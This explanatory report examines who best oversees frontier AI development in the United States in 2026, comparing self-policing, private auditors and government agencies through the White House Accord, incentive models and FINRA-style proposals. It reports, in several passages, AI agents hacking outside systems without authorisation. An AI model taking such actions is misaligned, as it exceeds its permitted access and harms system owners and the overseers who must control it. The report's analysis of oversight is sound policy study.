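# Who oversees AI development best: government experts, independent reviewers or the companies themselves?

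## The three kinds of oversight and how to compare them

Oversight of AI development means checking how companies train, use and release AI models, and getting any problems fixed. Most of the concern is with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a few companies build. Those companies can check themselves or let in independent reviewers, or a government can send its own experts. People disagree about which works best. The disagreement intensified in the United States in 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computer systems without authorisation and the government responded with a voluntary agreement instead of a law.

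### What there is to oversee

A frontier model goes through roughly three stages. The developer first trains it. The developer's own staff then use it, partly to test it and increasingly to do AI research. Finally, the developer may release it outside the company. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats release as a decision based on the results of risk evaluations. A company has several ways to release a model, such as releasing it gradually or keeping it on its own servers and giving customers access from there.

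AI models can be dangerous even before they are released. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) points out that companies run their most advanced models in-house for weeks or months before release, and the in-house version of a model may have weaker safety filters than the public one. Staff can misuse such a model, and intruders can try to steal it. The model can also do damage by itself, since developers now connect frontier models to software tools and other computer systems, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. This has already happened, according to Basu (2026), who writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* of OpenAI's models "hacking outside systems".

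Internal use can also cause harm more slowly. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes it as "upstream" of release because, when a company uses its best model to speed up its own research, choices that no outsider can see determine which models the public gets later and how soon. Outsiders notice faults in released products, and companies often fix them, but outsiders don't see the faults that arise in internal use.

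Rules have begun to cover the AI models that companies use internally. In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* described the governance of internal deployment as apparently absent. A year later, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* listed three sets of rules that cover it: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. All three require developers to plan for the risks of internal use and report on them. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* warns that the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" is so unclear that a model in daily use inside a company could escape the rules. An overseer who gets involved only at release may therefore be late, and one who relies on the company's reports sees only what the company chose to include.

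### Who can do it

Internal governance is a company's own means of controlling risk: safety teams, internal audit, board committees, trusts and written policies. One common policy is a safety framework, which specifies the safeguards that particular model capabilities trigger. On 28 September 2026, for example, OpenAI decided to halt the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). But the next day, according to Basu, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. Insiders may well be the first to know of a hazard, but their managers decide how to respond.

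People outside the company carry out independent review. An outside evaluator tests the models or examines the developer's practices. An audit is narrower, with a third party using non-public information to check the company's claims and practices against a stated standard. An oversight board is a standing panel of outsiders that reviews company decisions, with advisory or binding powers. In September 2023, eight AI companies promised the Biden administration that they would test the security of their systems before release, partly through independent experts, according to a White House (2023) fact sheet. The newest variant is the embedded evaluator, whose staff work inside a developer with continuing access to its systems, records or people. The first such contracts are very recent.

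Government expert bodies are public institutes, regulators or inspectorates that employ their own specialists. Some governments have set up institutes to test AI models. The United States also uses its security agencies. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. The National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the standards institute NIST are to build a classified benchmark for deciding which models qualify. The order rules out any licensing requirement.

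### Expert knowledge and public mandate

All three arrangements rely on experts. Societal oversight is scrutiny on behalf of the public through legislatures, courts, the press or citizens' panels, and its authority comes from representing people rather than from expertise. A senator or a juror doesn't need to know how to test a model, and an evaluator's skill doesn't give them the authority to speak for the public.

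The difference matters because some oversight questions have no technical answer. One is whether a company should be free to publish a frontier model openly, so that anyone can download and alter it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls that decision a matter of both "technocracy and politics". Tests can give some idea of how much the model would help an attacker, but they cannot determine how much extra danger the public should accept in return for the benefits.

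A government expert body can have both the knowledge and the mandate if it employs people who understand the test results and answers to elected politicians. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked for something like this combination in his response to the June order, saying he wanted safety frameworks to come from "democratic institutions, informed by technical expertise" (Fortune, 2026). But an institute can lose its specialists to better-paid industry jobs, and the benchmark under the June order is classified, so voters cannot judge whether the agencies have set it sensibly.

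### Four tests

Four questions apply to any overseer, public or private. The June order is a useful test case because its strengths and weaknesses are easy to see.

Independence is the overseer's freedom to report bad news without losing pay, position or future work. A company's safety team is paid by the company it checks, and an auditor hoping for next year's contract has a milder form of the same problem. Officials at the National Security Agency do not have this problem, but they work for an administration with its own interests, so independence from industry is not enough. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that an administration in conflict with a company could use early access against it. Tom's Hardware, which quotes him, notes that the Department of Defense had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that Anthropic was suing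 over it.

Competence is an overseer's ability to recognise a hazard in what they see. This gets harder as models improve. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told the Associated Press that "it's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing" (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). Her institute wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, so she has a position to defend, but auditors would find this as hard as anyone else.

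Access is the share of the relevant systems, records and people that the overseer can examine. Access is narrow under the June order because the agencies see a model only shortly before release, and only if it meets their threshold and the developer opts in. The developer can use the model internally for weeks or months before then without giving the agencies access.

Authority is the power to act on a finding, whether by publishing it, imposing a fine, ordering changes or stopping work. The order gives the agencies little authority. They have a say in which trusted partners receive a model early, but they have no licence they could withhold, so they cannot use the order to block a release.

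A high mark on one test does not make up for failure on another. An honest and skilled inspector finds nothing without access to the model. Even with full access, the inspector may find many problems but change nothing without the power to publish findings or order changes.

### The White House Accord

The main federal arrangement in the United States in December 2026 is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House lunch that day, but Microsoft did not sign the accord.

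The Accord is a single page. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* reproduces its main clauses, which commit each company to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what the models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The clause names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and also models that hack into technical systems or gain access to them in unintended ways.
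2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who makes a separate assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from everyone above and sees to it that the company deals with the problems.

The Accord covers training, which goes further than the 2023 promises to test models before release, but it is still voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text says only that "over time, it may make sense" to turn the steps into law. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told reporters it was "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks, in Basu's reading, treated the work as finished. Trump spoke of "self-regulation" and added that the Justice Department and the FBI supplied regulation automatically,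 according to the Associated Press. Those agencies mostly investigate after someone may have broken the law, rather than checking models during training.

On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the six companies to set dates. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, by 31 December 2026 the companies are to form their internal teams, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls. The wording is softer for the board committee, which they "will aim to" have meet by the end of January to review compliance. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* adds, from the same statement, that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and that they stressed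 the need to develop standards for auditing internal safety controls.

The auditor is due a month before the minimum standards, which is awkward because an audit needs a standard to check against. The third layer also checks only whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company could pass with controls that work as it intended but are too weak for the danger.

The external auditor's position on the four tests is mixed at best. Business Standard notes that the Accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company hires its own auditor, so independence and competence depend on whom it picks. The clause on auditors does not settle which records or staff they may examine. Their reports go to the board committee, and nothing in the four layers requires the reports to be published or penalizes ignoring them. If the committee is strong, the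 auditor's findings could influence the company's decisions, but outsiders would have difficulty telling whether they did.

The Accord exists alongside other rules, some of them compulsory. Illinois requires safety audits and California has created a process for validating AI auditors, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The firm also warns that the companies' regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would cover many of the same subjects as the Accord, including independent evaluation. Other proposals include compulsory incident reporting and continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, but the Associated Press found no clear consensus in early December on what could pass, even with Democrats about to take control of Congress.

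### What would count as working

Oversight can be measured by process, meaning what the overseer did, or by outcome, meaning what happened in the world. The number of faults that external auditors report in their first year is a process measure, while the number of accidents the oversight prevented is an outcome measure. Process measures are much easier to collect, but also much easier to misread. If the auditors report forty faults, they might be sharp or the company might be careless, and if they report none, the company's controls might be excellent or the auditors might have seen very little.

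Process measures are still useful. If two inspectors examine the same system and one finds twice as many real faults, the difference is evidence of their relative competence, but it doesn't show that anyone fixed the faults or that the faults would have hurt anyone.

Outcomes are hard to measure because an accident that oversight prevented leaves no trace. Researchers have to estimate the effect of oversight by comparing companies, or periods, with and without it. The Accord allows almost no such comparison because all six companies are to adopt all four layers on the same timetable, and they coordinate as they do it. If 2027 goes better than 2026, the cause could be the internal teams, the auditors, the boards, the state laws or luck. The layers also depend on one another. An external auditor who examines a company's monitoring may rely on logs that the internal staff keep, so poor internal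 governance can make a good auditor seem ineffective.

Where companies do have different oversight, they have often chosen it themselves. A firm that invites outside evaluators may already have been more careful, or it may have just had a safety scare. Either way, its later safety record reflects more than the evaluators' work.

The worst harms are also rare, which makes it hard to compare kinds of oversight by their results. As a made-up example, suppose that each of six companies has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that better oversight would cut this to 1 per cent. If the risks are independent and constant, the chance of no catastrophe in ten years (sixty company-years) is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30 per cent, under the worse oversight and 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 per cent, under the better. A decade without a catastrophe would thus be less than twice as likely under the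 better oversight. Waiting ten years would therefore provide only weak evidence about which oversight is better, and the models would change in the meantime.

Smaller incidents are more frequent than catastrophes and can stand in for them to some extent if they have similar causes. Even then, comparing incident counts requires care, because a company under closer scrutiny will probably report more incidents than one nobody is watching.

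## What theory predicts, and the case made for each kind of oversight

Serious accidents are too rare to settle quickly who oversees AI best, so much of the debate is about the incentives of companies, auditors and officials. Economists and legal scholars studied those incentives in trucking, accounting and food production long before anyone applied the results to AI. Their theories predict how each kind of oversight will go wrong, but not which kind is best.

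### When a firm takes a precaution

The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that people break a rule when they expect to gain more than they would lose from the penalty, after allowing for the chance of escaping it. A company under oversight is penalised only after the overseer has seen the relevant system, recognised the hazard and reported it. Linda DeAngelo, an accounting researcher, included the last two steps when she defined audit quality in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981) as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach and reports it.

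Put together, these ideas imply that a firm takes a precaution if

c < a × d × r × F

Here c is what the precaution costs the firm, minus any of the firm's own accident losses that it would prevent. On the other side, a is the share of the systems, records and people that the overseer can examine, d is the chance that the overseer detects a hazard there, r is the chance of a truthful report, and F is the penalty that follows. These four variables correspond, in order, to the four tests of access, competence, independence and authority.

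The example below is invented. The precaution costs 10, so the firm takes it only if the expected penalty is higher than 10.

| Overseer | Access (a) | Detection (d) | Truthful reporting (r) | Penalty (F) | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 30 | 4.32 |
| Auditor paid by the firm | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 50 | 5.25 |
| Government inspector | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 200 | 21.6 |
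| Government inspector, weak penalty | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 40 | 4.32 |
| Independent reviewer with insider access | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 50 | 28.35 |

The inspector looks far better than the auditor only because of the penalty of 200. The chance that a hazard ends up in a truthful report is 14.4 per cent with the internal team, 10.5 per cent with the auditor and 10.8 per cent with the inspector. If a legislature cuts the penalty to 40, the inspector deters no better than the firm's own staff. The independent reviewer reveals 56.7 per cent of hazards, so a penalty of 18 would be enough to deter the firm.

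The ranking would change with other numbers, so the table is not evidence about real overseers. It helps readers see which number each side in the debate wants to raise.

The model also leaves out hazards that nobody has recognised, and this limit matters a great deal in AI. It covers only hazards that a firm would neglect or hide, and no penalty can make a company guard against a danger it doesn't know about. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

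### Self-policing

The main argument for letting companies police themselves is that they know their own models best. Fortune (2026), in an article in favour of outside verification, accepts that most frontier safety expertise is inside the companies. The engineers who trained a model know which data they filtered and which tests they skipped. They can check the logs the same day and halt a run without first negotiating a contract.

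*There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an opinion piece by an adviser to the nuclear industry's self-regulator, argues that review by people who don't know what to look for "can be worse than nothing". It also distinguishes learning about new risks from punishing firms that break rules, two jobs that people tend to treat as one. Engineers from rival companies can do the first job well, and a company has less reason to hide a near miss from peers who can't fine it.

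In Washington, supporters of self-regulation mostly argue against creating an agency to oversee AI. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, calls such an agency "a DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with waiting in line. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he thinks it would hold back American technology companies while their models waited in long queues. City Journal says self-regulation offers "the best prospect for sensible measures", and KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) describes start-up founders and venture capitalists as delighted with the White House's approach.

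Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that the heads of three leading AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, all want outsiders to test frontier models before public release. They differ on how binding the tests should be. Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) reports that Amodei has called for binding rules like those for aircraft, while Altman prefers a "lighter touch" and says the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits.

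Cary Coglianese and David Lazer set out a theory for relying on a firm's own knowledge in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). A government can tell firms which equipment or methods to use, which works if the firms are much alike. It can instead limit the harm they cause, which works if inspectors can measure it. If firms differ and the harm is hard to measure, the government can require each firm to study its own hazards, write a plan to control them and follow it. Food producers already work under such rules, which require them to find the points in production where contamination could enter.

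Frontier AI fits that description well. Developers train and guard their models in different ways, and nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly. California and New York use a form of management-based regulation when they require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. Coglianese and Lazer still saw a need for oversight, because a firm can write an impressive plan and ignore it. Checking whether a plan is serious takes much of the expertise that the government hoped to do without.

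The main objection is that knowing about a hazard doesn't give a company enough reason to act on it. The internal team's r of 0.2 represents this in the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early so that a release stays on schedule.

Competition makes this worse, even for managers who care about safety. In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Mark Thomas (2026), a law student at Harvard, points out that Anthropic gave up its safety guarantee for new models because it saw no sense in keeping it "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that OpenAI cut its testing time before release. If a company spends longer on safety, it releases its model later and loses customers, and may then lose the investors who pay for its next one. Thomas calls this a collective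 action problem because each company might prefer that all of them take more care, but none gains by doing so alone.

Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, writes in *Slippery slop* that Meta's experiments in self-governance from about 2018 seemed designed more to hold off government scrutiny than to change the company's behaviour. She adds that jury trials later revealed that Meta had concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers.

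Defenders of self-policing reply that companies also fear disaster, since one firm's accident can ruin public trust in all of them, and that they fear heavier rules if they fail. The nuclear adviser in the Los Angeles Times supports this argument with examples from finance, biotechnology and aviation, but concedes that government "seems to have lost that ability to intervene credibly" in AI. This greatly weakens the argument, because without the threat of intervention it depends on goodwill and the fear of accidents. But the adviser may be too pessimistic about government. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The threat exists, but companies can't easily predict what would trigger it.

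Better incentives would not settle who gave the companies the right to decide. Fortune reports that when an interviewer asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." He said his own discomfort with such decisions was one reason he supported regulation.

### Private auditors and evaluators

Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. AVERI's founding paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposes that private auditors, commercial and non-profit, use confidential information to check developers' safety claims and practices. It also sets out assurance levels so readers know how far to trust a given audit.

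Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are more likely to raise doubts that even a good, close-knit internal team can talk itself out of. An auditor who has worked at several companies can also compare them and carry good practices from one to another. Companies that expect an audit may put stronger safeguards in place earlier.

The paper gives two reasons to prefer private auditors to government ones. First, most governments struggle to hire and keep specialists, and to adapt as quickly as the models change. Second, governments will already control regulation, law enforcement and national security policy, and the paper warns against concentrating AI oversight in any single institution. Governments would instead accredit auditors, set minimum standards and punish negligent audits. The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors", similar to the body that supervises the accountants of American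 listed companies.

Illinois has adopted part of this. In July 2026 its governor signed a law that will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries from January 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI supported the bill.

The main objection to audits that developers commission is that an auditor has a reason to please the developer that chooses and pays it. DeAngelo explained that learning a client's business is expensive, so an auditor makes its money by keeping the client for years, and the client can threaten to take that future income away. She thought large audit firms were safer, because a large firm that covered up for one client would risk losing many others.

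That protection would be weak in AI. Thomas expects an American industry body to have perhaps a dozen members, so any one of them could provide a large part of a specialist auditor's income. Having many clients isn't enough anyway. Brundage and colleagues cite the scandals at the energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients, but Enron's fees were a small part of the worldwide revenue of its auditor, Arthur Andersen. They mattered much more to the partners who handled the account and signed off the books.

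An auditor can also be biased without being dishonest. Max Bazerman and colleagues argued in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (1997) that people with a stake in the answer read ambiguous evidence in their own favour without noticing. Threatening auditors with punishment for lying doesn't cure a bias they don't know they have. Changing who chooses and pays them might, and researchers have tried this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

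AI evaluators depend on developers for access to the next model as well as for money. Brundage and colleagues note that needing access can put pressure on evaluators to avoid findings that would damage the relationship. Even an evaluator funded entirely by charitable grants would face this pressure. Evaluators who do speak up have little power. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

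Brundage and colleagues suggest several ways to address the payment problem. Insurers could pay for audits, since they lose money if they misjudge a risk. A regulator could pay from a common pool, or the whole industry could pay a levy. Auditors could disclose their financial ties, work under standard contracts that make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period before moving to or from a developer. They don't recommend any one way of paying, because there is little evidence on which works.

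In the invented example, reforms that raised the auditor's chance of reporting truthfully from 0.3 to 0.6 would increase the expected penalty from 5.25 to 10.5, just enough to make the firm take the precaution. Giving the auditor better access would increase the expected penalty further, but a developer has little reason to guarantee access to a harsh auditor unless a law requires it.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark take private oversight furthest. Under their plan, the government would set the required results, such as an acceptable level of a certain risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators and follow its rules. The regulators would compete, so one that found a cheaper or better way to test models would win business. The government would monitor the results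 and withdraw the licence of any regulator that did not achieve them.

This gives private firms a reason to invent better methods of oversight. But the AI companies would choose among the regulators, and a lenient one would obviously appeal to them. Hadfield and Clark recognise this danger and rely on the government to prevent it by checking results. Thomas thinks this undoes the advantage, because the government would have to develop and run its own tests to know whether the private regulators were doing their job, which would repeat their work. Judging the regulators is even harder for catastrophic risks, because a lenient regulator's clients could go ten years without a disaster by luck.

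Congress is considering a similar idea. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* describes "independent verification organizations", which appear in drafts of two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the Great American AI Act.

### An industry body on the model of FINRA

On 14 July 2026 Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a plan for something between an industry body and a government agency. In an interview with The Economist, carried in Hindustan Times' *Demis Hassabis has a plan to harness AI safely*, he said that a pure industry body wouldn't be adequate and that a regular agency "would not be able to move fast enough, or have the right resources". His model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers.

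Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes the following steps:

1. A new standards body chooses a set of benchmarks and updates them regularly. Any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as a frontier model, whatever country it comes from and whether or not its developer publishes it openly. Other models are exempt.
2. Developers voluntarily hand over frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. The body tests them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Federal agencies and the national laboratories help where national security is at stake.
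3. At first the body consults the developers on its tests. Later it builds its own and keeps them secret, so that developers can't tune their models to pass.
4. Once the process has proved itself, it becomes compulsory, and developers cannot deploy a frontier model in the United States unless it passes.

Industry would provide most of the money, enough to hire first-rate specialists and pay for computing. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. If the situation became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

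Such a body is attractive because it could afford the right people and eventually be backed by law. Thomas explains how FINRA does both. All of the more than 3,000 American brokerages have to join, and industry fees provide its $1.3 billion budget. FINRA writes detailed rules, inspects its members, and can fine them or ban them from the business for life. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, oversees FINRA, requires a majority of its directors to be independent of the industry, and has the final say on its rules. Minor rule changes take effect on publication, though the SEC has 60 days to reverse them, and larger ones often take a few months. Both routes are much faster than passing a law.

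In Thomas's version for AI, Congress would make membership compulsory and create a new agency to supervise the body. Compulsory membership solves the collective action problem, because no company loses customers by being careful if all of them have to be. A statute could also let rivals agree on safety rules without breaking antitrust law. He would build on the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group already involved in the Accord.

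According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised Hassabis's proposal. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. In August a Lawfare podcast discussed a FINRA-style regulator that the White House "may actually be about to stand up". The voluntary Accord followed in September.

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation because the state can do things for them that they can't do alone, such as keeping out new competitors, holding back substitutes and fixing prices. A few firms each stand to gain a lot from favourable rules, so they organise and spend money to get them, while millions of voters each lose so little that most of them never find it worth their time to learn why. He tested the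 theory partly on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s, which tended to be stricter where trucks competed more with the railways and looser where farmers owned many trucks.

Critics of company-led AI rules make much the same argument. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, warned against letting the companies form "a safety cartel". Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, says in the same article that she finds it suspicious that American companies are asking for a slower pace just as cheaper Chinese models undercut them, though she believes their fears about safety are real too. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, objects in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong* that Hassabis's plan would give companies too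 much influence over the body's operation, finances and organisation. She says that firms selling a product should not be the only ones deciding how much risk society accepts.

Thomas replies that every kind of regulation faces this danger, including the present arrangement, in which companies lobby in private. FINRA's procedures at least let the public comment. He also thinks rules are unlikely to keep out newcomers, because building a frontier model already costs billions of dollars and compliance costs little by comparison. This argument is convincing for companies that sell access to models on their own servers, but less so for developers who publish their models openly. Those developers could afford the tests and still face rules that no open model can satisfy, such as a duty to withdraw a model after release.

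Accusations of capture are easier to make than to check. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets a demanding standard of proof. An accuser has to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it. The book also distinguishes strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation still does some good but less than it should.

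By that standard, industry funding and a few approving chief executives don't prove capture, and even a partly captured body might be worth having. People disagree about FINRA's own record. According to Thomas, the SEC has consistently concluded that the model's advantages in expertise, flexibility and cost outweigh its weaknesses. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, finds "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately, even with the SEC's backing. Given this standard of proof, Congress could take the precaution of writing down what the AI standards body has to achieve before it starts work, so that later critics can measure it against those goals.

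Ramzanali and Lenhart, who quote Better Markets, point out that FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and that it works only because nearly a century of securities law and a government agency back it. Hassabis also wants federal oversight of his proposed body, but developers would take part voluntarily at first, so it would begin without a law to enforce. He expects the voluntary stage to be short, but only Congress can end it, and companies that do well under voluntary rules would have a strong incentive to tell Congress that the rules are working.

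### A public expert agency

Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to build the agency first. They argue that the United States has a "regulatory debt", similar to the "technical debt" programmers build up when quick fixes accumulate until nobody can add a feature without breaking something. For decades, they say, the country stretched old laws to cover new technologies, and it never properly regulated the data brokers, cloud providers and app stores on which AI companies now depend. Their proposed agency would enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection.

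The case for a public agency rests on powers that private bodies have only if the state grants them. An agency can compel a company to hand over records, impose a fine or forbid a release. It also answers to politicians whom voters can remove. And it can oversee companies that refuse to volunteer, which may well be the ones that most need oversight. Third Way calls direct government regulation "a straightforward solution" and considers giving the decision on release to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that already evaluates models.

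Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, has argued for years that industry standards need public enforcement. In the podcast *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler on AI Regulation* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2024), he said that existing agencies lack the culture, structure and personnel for the job, so the country would probably need a new agency. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), he objects that the Accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

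Opponents doubt that an agency could keep up. Thomas points out that much of what a regulator needs to know about an AI model is either secret or in the heads of the people who built it, and that government rules on hiring and pay make those people hard to recruit. In the theoretical model, such an agency is the inspector with a = 0.3 and d = 0.4. The same shortage would cause the queues that Sacks predicts, since an agency with too few testers has to delay AI models or approve them without enough testing.

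A lack of expertise can also lead to capture, even without lobbying. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, the political scientist Nolan McCarty showed that an agency with little expertise of its own in a complex subject has to rely on the industry for information and ends up with policies close to what the industry wants. An AI agency with little expertise would be in that position from the start.

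Koonin, in a paper from the Hoover Institution, argues that no single country can limit what AI systems are able to do, since dozens of nations work on them, researchers publish what they learn and anyone can buy the computing power. This is a fair objection to any national overseer, including a FINRA for AI. Hassabis thinks foreign developers will accept American rules because they want to sell in such a large market. But those rules would do little about a model that its developer never sells there.

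Supporters of government oversight reply that Congress can choose to pay for the skill an agency needs. It already lets several financial regulators pay more than the ordinary civil service does, and it could fund an AI agency from industry fees, as FINRA funds itself. The agency could also hire private auditors for some of the work while making the decisions itself. But Congress might not do any of this. Khan, who supports public regulation, complains that even popular bipartisan bills now fail to pass.

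Government oversight without a statute also has drawbacks. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, then lifted the restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this kind of action "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary rule-making. An agency working under a statute would at least have to give reasons that a court could examine.

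How an agency uses its powers matters as much as having them. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite pictured enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion. If the firm doesn't cooperate, the regulator moves up to a warning, then a civil fine, then criminal prosecution, and finally suspends or revokes the firm's licence. Most cases end near the base because the firm knows that harsher penalties can follow. A regulator that can only suspend or revoke licences is weaker than it looks, because companies know it will rarely dare to close them over a moderate fault.

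Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a draft bill that Anthropic shared privately with lawmakers, which set the bar for blocking a dangerous model so high that critics doubted anyone would ever use the power. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the bill. An AI law could also give an agency lesser powers, such as publishing a finding, fining the company or ordering it to restrict its own staff's use of a model, so that the agency could act on faults that fall short of a catastrophe.

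Ayres and Braithwaite also saw a danger in relying on persuasion at the base, because an official who deals with the same managers for years may start to go easy on them. They proposed giving a public-interest group access to all the information the regulator has, a seat in negotiations and the same right to take the company to court, so that the group could act if the official let a violation pass.

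In AI, that would mean showing a campaign group or a university laboratory the details of models that criminals and foreign governments would like to steal, so only a few people could have full access. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September come closest to the idea, but they would have no right to sue a company. Ramos also asks who selects them.

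## Experiments with auditors and inspectors

Researchers have studied overseers in pollution control, workplace safety and finance. Each study looked at one kind of overseer and measured how firms responded when one thing about it changed, either because the researchers changed it or because a law or an accident did. Nobody has run an experiment comparing companies that police themselves with companies that hire auditors and companies that face government inspectors. The study closest to the proposals for auditing AI companies took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

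### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court required factories likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the court barred audit firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to take away an auditor's certificate for false reporting.

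The safeguards failed. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report that a factory could buy an audit for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), although a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably skipped some readings. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them.

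The researchers and the regulator then tried a different system for two years. They included all 473 plants that private firms were supposed to audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They put about half the plants, chosen at random, under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
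3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Auditors knew the odds of a re-check but not when one would happen.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

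Near the end, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system, where the auditors had no reason to expect a re-check. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution.

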